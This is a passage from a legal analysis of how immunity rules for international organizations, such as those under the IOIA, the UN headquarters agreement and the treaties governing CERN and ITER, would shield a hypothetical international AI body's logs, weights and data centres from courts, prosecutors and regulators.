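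Sharing some documents with the police did not end the archives' protection. The Bank's founding treaties let it waive its employees' immunity but don't mention waiver for archives, so the court held that the archives' protection cannot be waived. The Bank can still hand over copies, which then stop being part of its archives, but the documents it keeps remain protected.

The court required an express waiver of employees' immunity. According to the law firm Steptoe, it worried that if cooperation counted as an implied waiver, the Bank would face different rules in each member state and would share less with the police.

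The same treaties allow "actions" against the Bank in some courts. The judges held that this clause didn't help the accused, because a demand for documents in a criminal case to which the Bank is not a party is not an action against the Bank. An AI charter with a similar clause might let the Ohio hospital group sue the organization without letting other people subpoena it.

The judges would have cancelled the production order even without immunity, since they thought the accused had not shown that the files were relevant to the wiretap dispute. But they dealt with immunity first and at length, and Congress also used the words "archives" and "inviolable" in the IOIA. A US judge doesn't have to follow *Wallace* but would probably take it seriously.

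BCCLA, a civil liberties association that took part in the case, had argued that the files might contain evidence of innocence, so an organization that starts a prosecution should sometimes lose its immunity by implication. Steptoe would have preferred an immunity that depends on good faith and is clearly waived when the Bank deliberately gives information to a state. These criticisms are persuasive where the organization itself made the accusation. In January 2017 an Ontario judge threw out the wiretaps, finding that the application for them rested largely on gossip and rumour, and the accused were acquitted. They succeeded without the Bank's files only because the police had copies of the tips.

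An AI body could easily end up in the Bank's position. Suppose the example organization notices a customer using its model to plan how to break into a hospital's network, and sends the FBI 40 of his conversations. He says the hospital hired him to test its security and that his other conversations would prove it. Under *Wallace* he could see the 40 conversations, but he couldn't force the organization to produce the rest.

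A US judge might be less willing to accept that result, because the Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to obtain witnesses and evidence. Steptoe expects constitutional questions if prosecutors use an organization's material as direct evidence. A judge who thought the remaining logs were inviolable could still exclude the 40 conversations or dismiss the charges.

### Documents that leave the organization

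An English case concerned documents that had already reached outsiders. The International Tin Council, a body of states that tried to stabilize the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 with enormous debts. Its papers appeared in a lawsuit between private companies, and the council asked the courts to keep them out of evidence. It claimed that some had been stolen, copied illicitly or obtained by bribing or deceiving its staff.

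According to a summary of *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, ruled in December 1987 that the council could not keep the documents out of evidence. The outcome depended on the judges' finding that the people who supplied them had the council's authority to do so, or appeared to have it.

Lord Bridge, by contrast, rejected the defendants' argument that inviolability restrains only the state, so that a thief could still put a stolen document in evidence. He reasoned that inviolability exists to keep communications private, and that a court would be approving the violation if it let the thief use the document. He would also have barred anyone who received the document from the thief from using it.

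If the example organization emails a safety report on its model to all 12 governments, a court in each country could probably treat that government's copy like any other government document, because the organization chose to send it. But if an engineer secretly copies the same report and gives it to the dairy's lawyers, the copy would be inadmissible in an English court under Lord Bridge's reasoning. This rule is hard on whistleblowers, since the reports they leak are often ones that an organization would never release.

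Material may lose its protection once it is widely published. In *Bancoult (No 3)* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that judges should have admitted a leaked US diplomatic cable that was already public. If somebody stole the organization's weights and posted them online, a novelist's expert could probably examine them for traces of her books, at least in England.

### Which AI assets are archives

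Whether property counts as "archives" matters more under the IOIA than under the UN convention. A plaintiff who overcomes the immunity in section 2(b) might still subpoena ordinary property, because the Act otherwise protects it only from search and confiscation. If courts follow *Wallace*, nobody can subpoena archives without the organization's consent. Neither the Act nor *Wallace* deals with AI assets, so applying them to those assets is reasoning by analogy.

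**Usage logs** are strong candidates for archives because they are stored records of the organization's work and would reveal a great deal about its members. If the French finance ministry uses the model to draft its budget, a US prosecutor with the logs could read the drafts. Many of the logs come from selling a commercial service, and the words in them belong partly to customers, which weakens the case, but *Wallace* makes no exception for commercial records. Customers can still hand over their own copies, so the Ohio hospital group could prove what it asked the model and what it got back.

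Source code is also a good candidate for protection, because staff write, store and read it. The organization's claim is weaker for code it downloaded from the internet or licensed from someone else, but anyone who needs that code can get it from the original source.

Training data is harder to classify. A novel in a training set is a stored document in the ordinary sense, which may be enough under *Wallace*. But the organization collected it as raw material, not as a record, and even a library that an organization keeps for its staff is not obviously part of its archives. A judge could reasonably distinguish the novel from the index that lists which books went into the model and where each came from. The index, which is what the novelist most needs, is a record of the organization's own work and so is more likely to be protected as part of its archives.

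**Model weights** have the weakest claim to be archives. Nobody wrote the numbers or can read them as a document, and the organization uses the file to serve customers. The organization could answer that a record doesn't have to be readable. Computers store many archives in forms that people can't read directly, and researchers have extracted long passages of training text from some models. This argument is reasonable, but a judge would probably find it more natural to call the weights property.

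In a suit under the commercial activity exception, a court might be able to order the organization to let an expert test a copy of the weights, even though officials could not search the server for them. The organization would argue that the order amounts to a search. The plaintiff may not need the order, because anyone can buy access to the model and record its answers.

### Millions of chat logs

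The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers joined it. They sought ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The district judge thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough.

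The plaintiffs had first asked for 120 million conversations. In July 2026 they accused OpenAI of hiding evidence and asked the judge to sanction the company, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They said an OpenAI engineer's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims about what it could search. They also allege that before the lawsuit began, OpenAI had gathered about 78 million anonymized conversations for its own study of copying, according to Сизов's Ukrainian-language report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026).

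The publishers also obtained internal messages, including one in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). The message is useful to the Times because a court is less likely to excuse copying that replaces the original. In early November 2026, the parties were waiting for a judge to rule on whether the case, which covers 10.8 million works, could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

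If the example organization had run ChatGPT, the publishers might have been able to sue it, because selling a chatbot is commercial activity. But the organization could have claimed that the logs, the index of training data and the messages were archives. If the judge had agreed, the publishers would have had to rely on their own experiments with the chatbot, on customers willing to share their conversations, and on whatever the organization chose to release. They could still have shown that the chatbot sometimes reproduces an article, but it would have been very hard to show how often.

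If the organization relied on helpful documents from its archives and withheld the rest, the judge could refuse to admit the helpful ones. She might also let the jury assume that the missing logs were unfavourable, as courts sometimes do when a party withholds evidence. The organization would have a strong objection that this penalizes it for using a legal right.

A company that moves its logs to an immune body during a lawsuit can still face court orders over them. In US litigation, parties must preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and they must produce documents they control even if someone else holds them. If OpenAI transferred its logs but kept a contractual right to copies, a judge could order it to use that right. If it kept no such right, the judge could punish OpenAI for putting the evidence out of reach. Either order would be addressed to OpenAI, so the organization's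 immunity wouldn't block it.

### Copies held by a cloud company

The cloud company that stores the example organization's usage logs has no immunity of its own, but the Stored Communications Act is likely to hinder a private plaintiff who subpoenas the company. The Act generally forbids businesses that store data for the public to give the contents to private litigants without the customer's consent.

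Prosecutors can get contents with a warrant, and since 2018 US law has required providers to produce data they control even when the server is abroad. A warrant addressed to the cloud company would therefore cover a copy of the logs stored in Ireland. Transnational Litigation Blog lists storing data on US servers as one of the reasons organizations are exposed to US law.

Section 2(c) should still protect the logs. It bars searches of an organization's property "by whomsoever held", and a warrant to copy the organization's files looks like a search of its property. The government might argue that it is only asking a private company for data on its own machines, but that argument is weak if the contract says the organization owns the logs.

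The archives clause offers less certain protection. It doesn't repeat the words "by whomsoever held", and under *Wallace* a copy sent to an outside party is no longer part of the archives. A prosecutor could argue that uploading a log to a cloud company counts as sending it to an outside party. The better view is that paying someone to store a document differs from giving it to them to read. The Bank sent its documents to the police for them to use, while a cloud company isn't supposed to read the logs it stores. Still, no court has applied *Wallace* to cloud storage, so an organization concerned about the risk would keep its most sensitive records on its own machines.

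The organization also might not learn of a warrant in time to claim immunity. Judges can order a cloud company to keep a warrant secret from its customer, so the FBI could have copies of the data before the organization knew. Encryption would help if only the organization had the keys, because the company could then hand over only encrypted data, but this doesn't work for logs that the company has to process.

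Investigators can still ask in the usual way for the cloud company's own records, such as account login times.

### Prosecutors and grand juries

Suppose the FBI investigates the attack on the dairy. It can examine the dairy's computers with the owner's permission, and they may show where the agent came from and what it did. To find out who launched the agent, prosecutors would want the organization's records. They could ask a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret before prosecutors charge anyone, to subpoena those records.

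The D.C. Circuit considered such a subpoena in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena* (2019). A company owned by an unnamed foreign country had refused to produce records, and the trial judge fined it $50,000 for each day it did not comply. The company argued that the FSIA made it immune and that its own country's law forbade it to comply. The court rejected both arguments. It assumed, without deciding, that the FSIA applied in criminal matters, and found that the statute's commercial activity exception covered the subpoena.

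Four years later, in April 2023, the Supreme Court removed the need for an exception by holding that the FSIA gives foreign states and their companies no immunity in criminal proceedings. The case concerned Halkbank, a bank owned by the Turkish state, which prosecutors had charged in 2019 with helping Iran evade US sanctions. The Court sent the case back to the Second Circuit to decide whether judge-made common law protected the bank instead.

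The Second Circuit ruled against Halkbank in October 2024. The judges found that the government's decision to prosecute was consistent with the common law, which doesn't give a state-owned company absolute immunity from prosecution for commercial conduct. The Supreme Court declined to take the case again a year later.

The charges against Halkbank never went to trial. The bank reached an agreement with the US Justice Department in March 2026, and the case was paused for 90 days, according to Haberler's *Halkbank'ın ABD'deki Davası Düştü* (2026). The two sides then asked the court to dismiss the case, and the bank announced on 17 June 2026 that the court had approved the dismissal, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank* reports. The agreement leaves the earlier rulings on immunity in place.

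These rulings may affect international organizations through section 2(b). According to Transnational Litigation Blog, the Supreme Court explained in *Jam* that judges applying that section may have to look to "the common law, the law of nations, or a statute". After *Halkbank*, the statute provides no immunity in a criminal case, so the example organization would have to rely on the common law or the law of nations.

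The organization would argue that the IOIA compares it with foreign governments, not with the companies they own. Traditionally, one state's courts don't try another state for a crime, and the Second Circuit's ruling concerned only a company. Prosecutors would reply that the organization acts like a company when it sells access to models, and would ask the judge to defer to the government's decision to bring charges. The statute's wording favors the organization, but judges have often deferred to the government on common-law immunity, and the government could revoke the organization's designation if prosecutors lost.

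Sanctions are the most likely source of legal trouble. Transnational Litigation Blog warns that US sanctions can apply to organizations with no presence in the United States. Its example is the Houthis in Yemen, whom the first Trump administration designated as a terrorist group without exempting international organizations that dealt with them. An AI body that sold or gave a hospital in Houthi territory access to its model could have faced a criminal investigation, even if the model ran in France. The blog advises organizations to check that they have licences for everything they do in such places.

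Even if prosecutors could charge the organization, section 2(c) would still apply. They couldn't search the Virginia data centre without an express waiver, and they would have to argue over whether the logs were archives before getting any of them. The organization could be a criminal defendant and still hold most of the evidence. A judge could fine it for refusing a valid subpoena, but immunity from execution would make the fine hard to collect.

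Section 2(c) is slightly less clear about seizure than about search. The only taking it mentions is confiscation, which usually means taking property for good, whereas the UN convention also bars "any other form of interference". A prosecutor might therefore argue that section 2(c) allows agents to take a server temporarily as evidence. This is unlikely to matter much, because agents would normally have to search the building to find the server.

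### Staff as witnesses

The FBI might prefer to question the engineer who ran the test. Under the U.S. Code, an organization's officers and employees are immune from "suit and legal process" relating to acts they performed in their official capacity and within their functions. In *Wallace*, the Canadian judges read similar words to cover subpoenas as well as lawsuits and prosecutions. Running a test for the organization is official work, so the engineer could probably refuse to testify about it.

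An AI body could easily overlook the limits of this protection. The organization must notify the Secretary of State of each person to be covered, and the Secretary must accept them, so a contractor who never went through that process might have to testify. US citizens qualify, although another part of the same section, which covers matters such as entry to the country, excludes them. Only the organization can waive the immunity, and if it does, the engineer can't use it to refuse to testify.

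The immunity protects its holder from being forced to give evidence, and nothing in the provision makes it a crime for him to speak voluntarily, even if the organization objects. His contract may forbid it, however, and any documents he brings could fall under Lord Bridge's objection to stolen archives.

Staff immunity wouldn't protect an engineer who sold the weights on the side, but the proof would probably be in the organization's access records. As the victim, the organization would presumably hand over those records, though under *Wallace* it could choose which ones.

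### What investigators could reach

The table assumes that the organization owns the asset, has only IOIA immunity and has not waived it. A subpoena must also overcome the immunity in section 2(b), through one of the FSIA's exceptions in a civil case or the common-law argument in a criminal one. Staff immunity is the same for every asset, so the last column lists outsiders who could testify.

| Asset | Subpoena to the organization | Search warrant | Seizure by officials | Testimony from outsiders |
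|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Possible if they are only property | Barred | Confiscation barred; temporary seizure disputed | The supplier's engineers, on the original training |
| Source code | Probably barred, as archives | Barred | Same as weights | Outside programmers, on code they wrote |
| Training data | Disputed for the texts; probably barred for the index | Barred | Same as weights | The supplier's staff, on what they collected |
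| Usage logs on its own machines | Probably barred, as archives | Barred | Same as weights | Customers, on their own conversations |
| Usage logs with the cloud company | Probably barred, as archives | Probably barred, but the organization may learn of it too late | Same as weights | Cloud staff, on the company's own records |
| Chips and data centres | An order to allow inspection might count as a search | Barred | Same as weights | Builders and chip suppliers, on what they delivered |

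## Host-state agreements and the reach of national regulators

Prosecutors usually act after something has gone wrong, while a safety regulator wants to test a model, inspect the data centre and, if necessary, stop a training run before anyone gets hurt. Its power to do this to an international organization depends largely on the organization's host-state agreement.

These agreements differ a great deal. At UN headquarters in New York, local fire rules apply, but fire inspectors need permission to enter. CERN follows only its own rules on personal data. ITER, the international fusion project in southern France, must obey French nuclear safety law, and in 2022 the French regulator held up the assembly of its reactor.

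### The usual clauses

The headquarters agreement that the United Nations (1947) signed with the United States covers most of the topics that later agreements cover.

Under section 9, federal, state and local officials need the Secretary-General's consent to enter the headquarters district on duty, and court papers can't be delivered or private property seized there without it. The section has no exception for emergencies. *The International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Scotland) Order 2009* includes one for CERN, presuming the Director-General's consent if there is a fire or other disaster and nobody can reach the Director-General in time. An agreement covering a data centre needs the same exception. Its drafters should decide whether an AI agent attacking outside computers counts as a disaster, because the Scottish wording is unclear on this point.

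Section 9 also requires the UN to prevent the district from becoming a refuge for people avoiding arrest or court papers. This duty covers people, not property or data, so it wouldn't keep a company from moving a model there to avoid a deletion order.

Under Section 7 of the UN Headquarters Agreement, US law stays in force in the headquarters district and US courts keep jurisdiction over what happens there, unless the agreement or the UN's convention on immunities provides otherwise. Section 8 lets the UN make regulations for the district that override inconsistent US law. If the US and the UN disagree about whether a regulation is valid, arbitrators decide, and the regulation applies in the meantime.

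The UN has used this power sparingly, as in 1986, when it limited the damages it pays for injuries on the site. An AI body could use it more broadly. If the example organization had the same power in Virginia, it could write its own rules for testing models, and conflicting US rules would not apply until the arbitration ended, by which time the model in dispute might be obsolete. However, Section 8 preserves the reasonable application of US fire regulations, and an AI agreement could preserve US rules on model testing in the same way.

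Under section 17, US authorities must use their powers to get the district electricity, water and other services on equitable terms. In a shortage, they must treat its needs as equal to those of essential US government agencies. This matters more for a data centre than for an office tower, since 50,000 accelerators could easily draw 70 megawatts. If Virginia's grid operator wanted to cut off data centres first during a heatwave, it would have to treat this one differently.

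An annex to the UN's headquarters agreement requires the UN to give passes to city workers who inspect and repair pipes and cables. This is a modest precedent for AI inspectors, because the UN agreed in advance to let outsiders in for a defined purpose.

The United States may not impede travel to and from UN headquarters by UN officials and representatives of member states, whatever its relations with their governments. If they need visas, it must issue them free and promptly. CERN's legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, pointed out in the CERN Bulletin article *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* that without such privileges, a state could choose which staff got work permits. The same travel and visa rules, applied to an AI laboratory, might oblige the host state to admit engineers from a country that the host suspects of spying.

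Section 21 of the UN headquarters agreement sends disputes between the UN and the United States to three arbitrators. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's UN observer mission. The International Court of Justice advised in 1988 that the United States had to arbitrate, and a federal judge in New York then refused to order the closure because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the agreement. A court might likewise read a general US law on AI as not overriding the example organization's agreement. If Congress named the organization and clearly overrode its agreement, US judges would follow the statute, even though the United States would be breaking a treaty.

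The Netherlands and the UN have made a host-state agreement for at least one AI office, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague, which is part of the UN's crime research institute. The agreement's definitions, published on the Dutch government's site Overheid.nl (2017), refer to the UN's 1946 convention and to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Host-state agreements often build on general treaties like these, so a lawyer has to read the agreement and the treaties together.

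### Having to obey a law without facing enforcement

Since immunity doesn't cancel an obligation, two questions need separate answers: whether a law applies to the organization, and whether anyone can enforce it.

UN headquarters is the standard example of a place where law applies without ordinary enforcement. Most US law covers the building, but officials can't enter to check compliance, and the UN's convention bars lawsuits against the organization. By contrast, Switzerland's federal data protection statute excludes data processed by organizations that have immunity from Swiss courts, so Geneva's international organizations can't violate it.

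The distinction has practical consequences. If the law applies, the organization does wrong by breaking it, other members can object on that ground, and a contractor can reasonably refuse to help. An arbitrator might also award damages. If the law doesn't apply, critics have to rely on the organization's own rules.

### CERN's own rules

CERN states on its privacy site that it is not subject to any national or equivalent jurisdiction and processes personal data "solely in accordance with its internal legislation". A person who objects must use CERN's internal procedures or, failing those, arbitration.

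In support, CERN quotes guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. According to the guidance, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies without prejudice to the immunities of international organizations. This is narrower than CERN's own claim, because it preserves immunities, which stop enforcement, but doesn't establish that the GDPR never applies to an international organization. The difference may not help an objector much in practice, because a regulator still couldn't take CERN to court.

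The GDPR restricts people who send personal data to an international organization, and those people have no immunity. If a hospital in Lyon wanted to give the example organization patient records for training, the French data protection authority could stop the hospital. The authority would have far less power once the records had arrived.

CERN's protection comes from several agreements. The preamble to its 2004 protocol, on Overheid.nl, lists one with Switzerland from 1955 and one with France from 1965, revised in 1972. The protocol gave CERN similar protection in other member states and came into force in 2007, after 12 of them ratified it. Switzerland and France did not join because their agreements remained in force.

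CERN wanted the protocol mainly because of its largest collider, which has 1,232 large magnets. More than twenty firms in about ten countries made and assembled the parts, which kept crossing EU borders on their way to Geneva. According to Gröniger-Voss, these crossings caused costly tax problems that the customs privileges in Switzerland and France could not solve. An AI body that moves accelerator chips between countries could have the same trouble if its host states were the only ones that had granted it privileges.

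The protocol also makes CERN immune from the courts of the states that joined. Staff can instead take complaints to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, and experts appointed by the two sides decide disputes with contractors.

CERN accepts more outside scrutiny of radiation than of data. Its site crosses the Franco-Swiss border, and two sets of national rules would be hard to follow in one tunnel. In November 2010, CERN, France and Switzerland signed an agreement that sets a common framework for radiation protection across the whole site. CERN remains responsible for safety, while the two national regulators review its work and make joint visits.

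This arrangement would suit an AI body with data centres in two countries, since inspectors could share their findings and apply one standard. However, it depends on cooperation, and a regulator that visits by agreement has less power than one that can refuse a licence.

States can also control the content of an organization's own rules. Britain, Japan and Italy did so when they set up GIGO, the organization that runs their joint fighter aircraft programme. The treaty text in *国際機関等の特権及び免除に関する条約(抜粋)* (2024), from Japan's official gazette, Kanpo, requires GIGO's steering committee to adopt a data protection regulation consistent with the members' relevant laws. Like CERN, GIGO writes its own rules, but its treaty sets a standard for them. The weakness is that someone still has to check whether the regulation meets that standard and whether staff follow it.

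An outsider may be able to challenge in court what the host government does for an organization. *Girod de l'Ain and Others* (1990), a French case, concerned a decree to acquire land that CERN would lease as it expanded further into France. French courts could examine, among other issues, whether the project's environmental studies were adequate. People living near the example organization's French data centre might similarly challenge a building permit or a decree taking their land, because the defendant would be the French state. This works best before construction, while the organization still needs something from the government.

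### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER's members took the opposite approach on safety. They are Euratom (the EU's nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Their agreement accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006).

Article 14 requires ITER to observe French law on public and workplace health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, nuclear substances, environmental protection and protection from malicious acts. Article 12 gives ITER the immunities it needs for its work, but these do not "diminish or affect" its duty to comply with those laws. Article 7 makes the Director-General responsible for compliance and for obtaining the necessary permits.

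ITER's *Rules and regulations* explains that the organization relies on its own rules outside those fields. For instance, French safety law applies to a worker's exposure to radiation, but ITER's own staff regulations cover pay.

The founders also required Council decisions on article 14 matters to have the agreement of the "Host Party", Euratom. The other six members therefore can't vote to ignore a French safety requirement, even if they pay most of the cost of obeying it.

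ITER agreed to go through French licensing as a "basic nuclear installation", the category that covers French nuclear power stations (Poole 2011, *Safety at ITER*). France authorized the installation in 2012, but ITER still needed the regulator's approval at certain stages, including the start of irreversible assembly.

In January 2022 the regulator withheld that approval, just as ITER was about to weld together the first sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. The regulator was concerned about radiation shielding, the load on the building's foundations and the fit between the sections. ITER itself found defects that needed long repairs, so the regulator was not the only cause of the delays that followed.

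The French regulator declined to give an approval that ITER was obliged to obtain, so it did not have to sue ITER or enter its site by force. Article 12 preserves ITER's duty to obey safety law but does not expressly remove its immunity from lawsuits, and article 15, on compensation for damage, states that it does not waive immunity. A licensing requirement avoids much of this problem because the organization has to satisfy the regulator before it may proceed.

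Submitting to a host state's regulator gives up some of the independence that immunity is meant to provide. If France had invented a safety concern to slow ITER down for political reasons, the other members could have objected, but article 25 offers only consultation, mediation and any further procedure the parties agree on, so no party has to accept arbitration. Members of an AI body would have more reason to worry, because there is much less agreement about how to test a frontier model than about how to measure radiation. They might accept a host's licensing requirement only if independent experts could quickly review a refusal.

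### Organizations that already run large computers

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organization based in Reading, England, with a data centre in Bologna, Italy. It has issued operational forecasts from its own AI model since February 2025, so CERN would not be the first international body to hold AI assets if its plan with Mistral goes ahead.

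ECMWF's founding states gave it a separate protocol on privileges and immunities, and it made a further agreement with Italy before moving its computers there. The protocol protects ECMWF's premises and archives and gives it immunity from courts within its "official activities", with exceptions that include damage from road accidents and the enforcement of arbitration awards.

Running a weather model is clearly an official activity of a weather centre. Renting spare processors to a film studio is less clear, and a court might treat it as outside the immunity. The example organization sells model access to the public, so it would raise the same question if its charter used the phrase "official activities". The charter could resolve this by expressly including or excluding paid services. ECMWF has had little reason to find out how far its immunity covers its AI work. It publishes the weights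 of its AI forecasting model, so anyone can examine them without entering the building.

EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing Joint Undertaking, has very different protection. It owns several of Europe's largest public computers, including Leonardo, which is in the same Bologna technology park as ECMWF's data centre. National computing centres operate the machines under contract.

As an EU body, EuroHPC comes under the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities. The protocol makes EU premises and archives inviolable and bars anyone from seizing EU property without permission from the EU's Court of Justice. But the EU has no general immunity from suit. The Court of Justice hears some claims against EU bodies, including claims for damage they cause, and national courts can hear others.

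The EU's AI Act also covers EU bodies. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees their AI systems and can fine the bodies. Petropoulos and colleagues recommended a Joint Undertaking for a "CERN for AI" because it would be quick to set up. For anyone worried about accountability, a better argument is that a Joint Undertaking would leave the laboratory under a court and a regulator, while an intergovernmental organization modelled on CERN would largely escape both.

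### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposed organization has a signed charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said the organization had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

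The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's immunities remain unknown because China does not appear to have published the charter's text or any host-state agreement. A summary in CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists the charter's main subjects as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. It doesn't mention immunity, but the list is incomplete, and founding treaties often leave the details of immunity to a later agreement.

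China will probably sign a host-state agreement with the new organization, as it did in 2016 with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing and the New Development Bank in Shanghai. The agreement would matter more if the organization began to store models or run data centres. For now, its planned work is training, joint research and matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. The summary also includes a promise that members won't face unnecessary limits on developing AI.

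### Whether AI laws cover an international organization

The EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning international organizations directly. Article 2(4) exempts them when they use AI systems under agreements for police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided they adequately protect people's rights. INTERPOL might qualify when it helps French police with a case.

The exemption would be pointless if the Act never covered international organizations, so the natural reading is that the Act can apply to them when the exemption does not. If the example organization sold its model to French hospitals, it would be placing the model on the EU market and would have to follow the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If it trained the model in France but supplied it only to Americans, those rules might not apply, because the Act mostly regulates what reaches the EU market or people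 in the EU.

For general-purpose models, the Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and, where necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Evaluators can request access through the ordinary online interface or deeper access, including to source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the example organization had no sales beyond its $200 million, 3% would be $6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

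Article 2(4) does not remove immunities that a treaty grants, but the treaty has to bind the authority concerned. If France signed the host-state agreement and the EU did not, the Commission could argue that France's promise didn't limit the Commission's powers. EU law protects some treaties that member states made before joining, but a new agreement for an AI body would not get that protection. France might then have promised the organization something that EU law forbids it to deliver. ITER's founders avoided this problem by making Euratom a party. An AI body with premises in France should likewise get the EU's agreement before it relies on its immunity there.

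The AI Act also requires many model providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. An organization based in Geneva might need one even though it has a data centre in France. If it appointed a Paris law firm, the firm would not have immunity merely because its client did, and the Commission could ask the firm for the documents the Act requires representatives to keep.

US bills raise the same preliminary question. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. Developers could not deploy a model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

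The bill applies to a "person" who develops advanced AI. US courts often presume that the word excludes governments unless Congress indicates otherwise, and an organization made up of 12 governments would claim the same exclusion. Congress could settle this by adding international organizations to the definition. That would make the organization subject to the law, but wouldn't by itself let officials search the data centre.

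Another bill, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before they are exported. It mainly concerns the companies that make and export chips. If it applied to the accelerators bound for France, the US government could learn where they were without asking the example organization.

### Five regulatory tools against the example organization

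Suppose the organization has only IOIA protection in Virginia. Its agreements with France and Switzerland resemble CERN's, with inviolable premises and immunity from suit, but neither includes a safety article like ITER's. Suppose also that the organization refuses to cooperate and that a relevant AI law applies. The results in the table are inferences, since no regulator has tried any of this.

| Tool | Virginia | France | Geneva |
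|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | A court might enforce it for ordinary property, but probably not for archives | Not enforceable against the organization | Not enforceable against the organization |
| Model evaluation | Works through purchased access; a court might order deeper tests | Works through purchased access only | Works through purchased access only |
| On-site inspectors | Barred as a search, unless the organization consents | Barred without consent | Barred without consent |
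| Stop order | A court might enforce it against commercial activity | Not enforceable against the organization | Not enforceable against the organization |
| Fine | A court might uphold it, but collection would be very hard | Not enforceable against the organization | Not enforceable against the organization |

Immunity limits evaluation less than a regulator's other powers, because the regulator can buy access to the model like any other customer. It can then ask the model for help with a cyberattack and record the answers. It can't inspect the training data this way, or test a version that staff use internally. The organization could also close the regulator's account.

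The International Organizations Immunities Act (IOIA) protects an organization's property from search but, unlike the UN agreement, doesn't make its premises inviolable. A regulator in Virginia might therefore argue that walking through a server hall to check the locks is not a search. The argument is weak, because the Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that a city's routine housing inspection was a search under the Constitution. Congress may have meant something narrower by "search" in the IOIA, but a judge would probably start from the ordinary constitutional meaning.

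A stop order is more likely to succeed in Virginia. A federal agency suing to stop the organization from selling an unsafe model could rely on the commercial activity exception. Training a model for members' own use might also count as commercial, since private companies train models and courts ignore the purpose of the activity. But a judge would have trouble enforcing the order if the organization ignored it. The President could apply more pressure by threatening to revoke the organization's designation.

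Regulators would have less to act on in Geneva, where the headquarters has managers and records but no data centre. Switzerland also has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's. Swiss officials could raise a concern with the organization's director or, if Switzerland had a seat on the council, raise it there.

Regulators in all three places would have more success acting against companies that do business with the organization. A US agency could forbid hospitals to use the model, and the European Commission could act against a French company that built the model into its own product. Those orders would cut the organization's income, though they wouldn't stop it from training a more dangerous model for its members.

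An ITER-style article would change the French case most if it required the organization to follow French law on AI safety and get approval before any training run above a certain size. The regulator could then withhold approval until its inspectors had been given access and had finished their work. The host-state agreement would still need to state the inspectors' right of entry, so that a licence dispute did not become a dispute over the inviolability of the premises.

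ITER can't avoid its French licence by relocating, because its reactor weighs 23,000 tonnes. The example organization, however, could copy a two-terabyte model from France to Virginia in about half an hour over a fast connection and continue training there. It could therefore easily avoid a safety article in the French agreement unless its charter imposed the same approval requirement at every site.

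## Courts outside the United States and the duty to offer another remedy

If the example organization's model hurt somebody in France, the victim might sue there. Most courts outside the United States apply functional immunity, which gives an organization the protection it needs to do the work its members created it to do. A French judge would probably not begin by asking whether the organization was engaged in commerce, because a commercial act can be immune if it serves that work. A government's purchase of army boots is commerce under United States law, but a NATO headquarters defeated a suit in the Netherlands over fuel bills because the fuel was for its mission in Afghanistan.

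Not every country follows this rule. Italian courts have limited immunity to non-commercial activity. August Reinisch, who leads the International Law Commission's work on these disputes, treats such rulings as a separate category in his *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (2025).

Functional immunity is a weak limit because organizations do very little that is unconnected to their functions. An AI body chartered to train and supply models could connect almost any contract or accident to that task. In Europe, human rights law provides a more useful limit. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states including France and Switzerland, gives people the right to have a court or tribunal decide their civil claims. If a national court turns someone away because of immunity, that person can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The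 complaint is against the state whose court refused the case, since the organization can't be a defendant there.

### Two programmers in Darmstadt

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, began working at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt in 1977. They were never formally the agency's employees. A British company supplied them at first, then a Dublin company, and for some years they worked through their own firms. In October 1990 the Dublin company told them their contracts would end in December.

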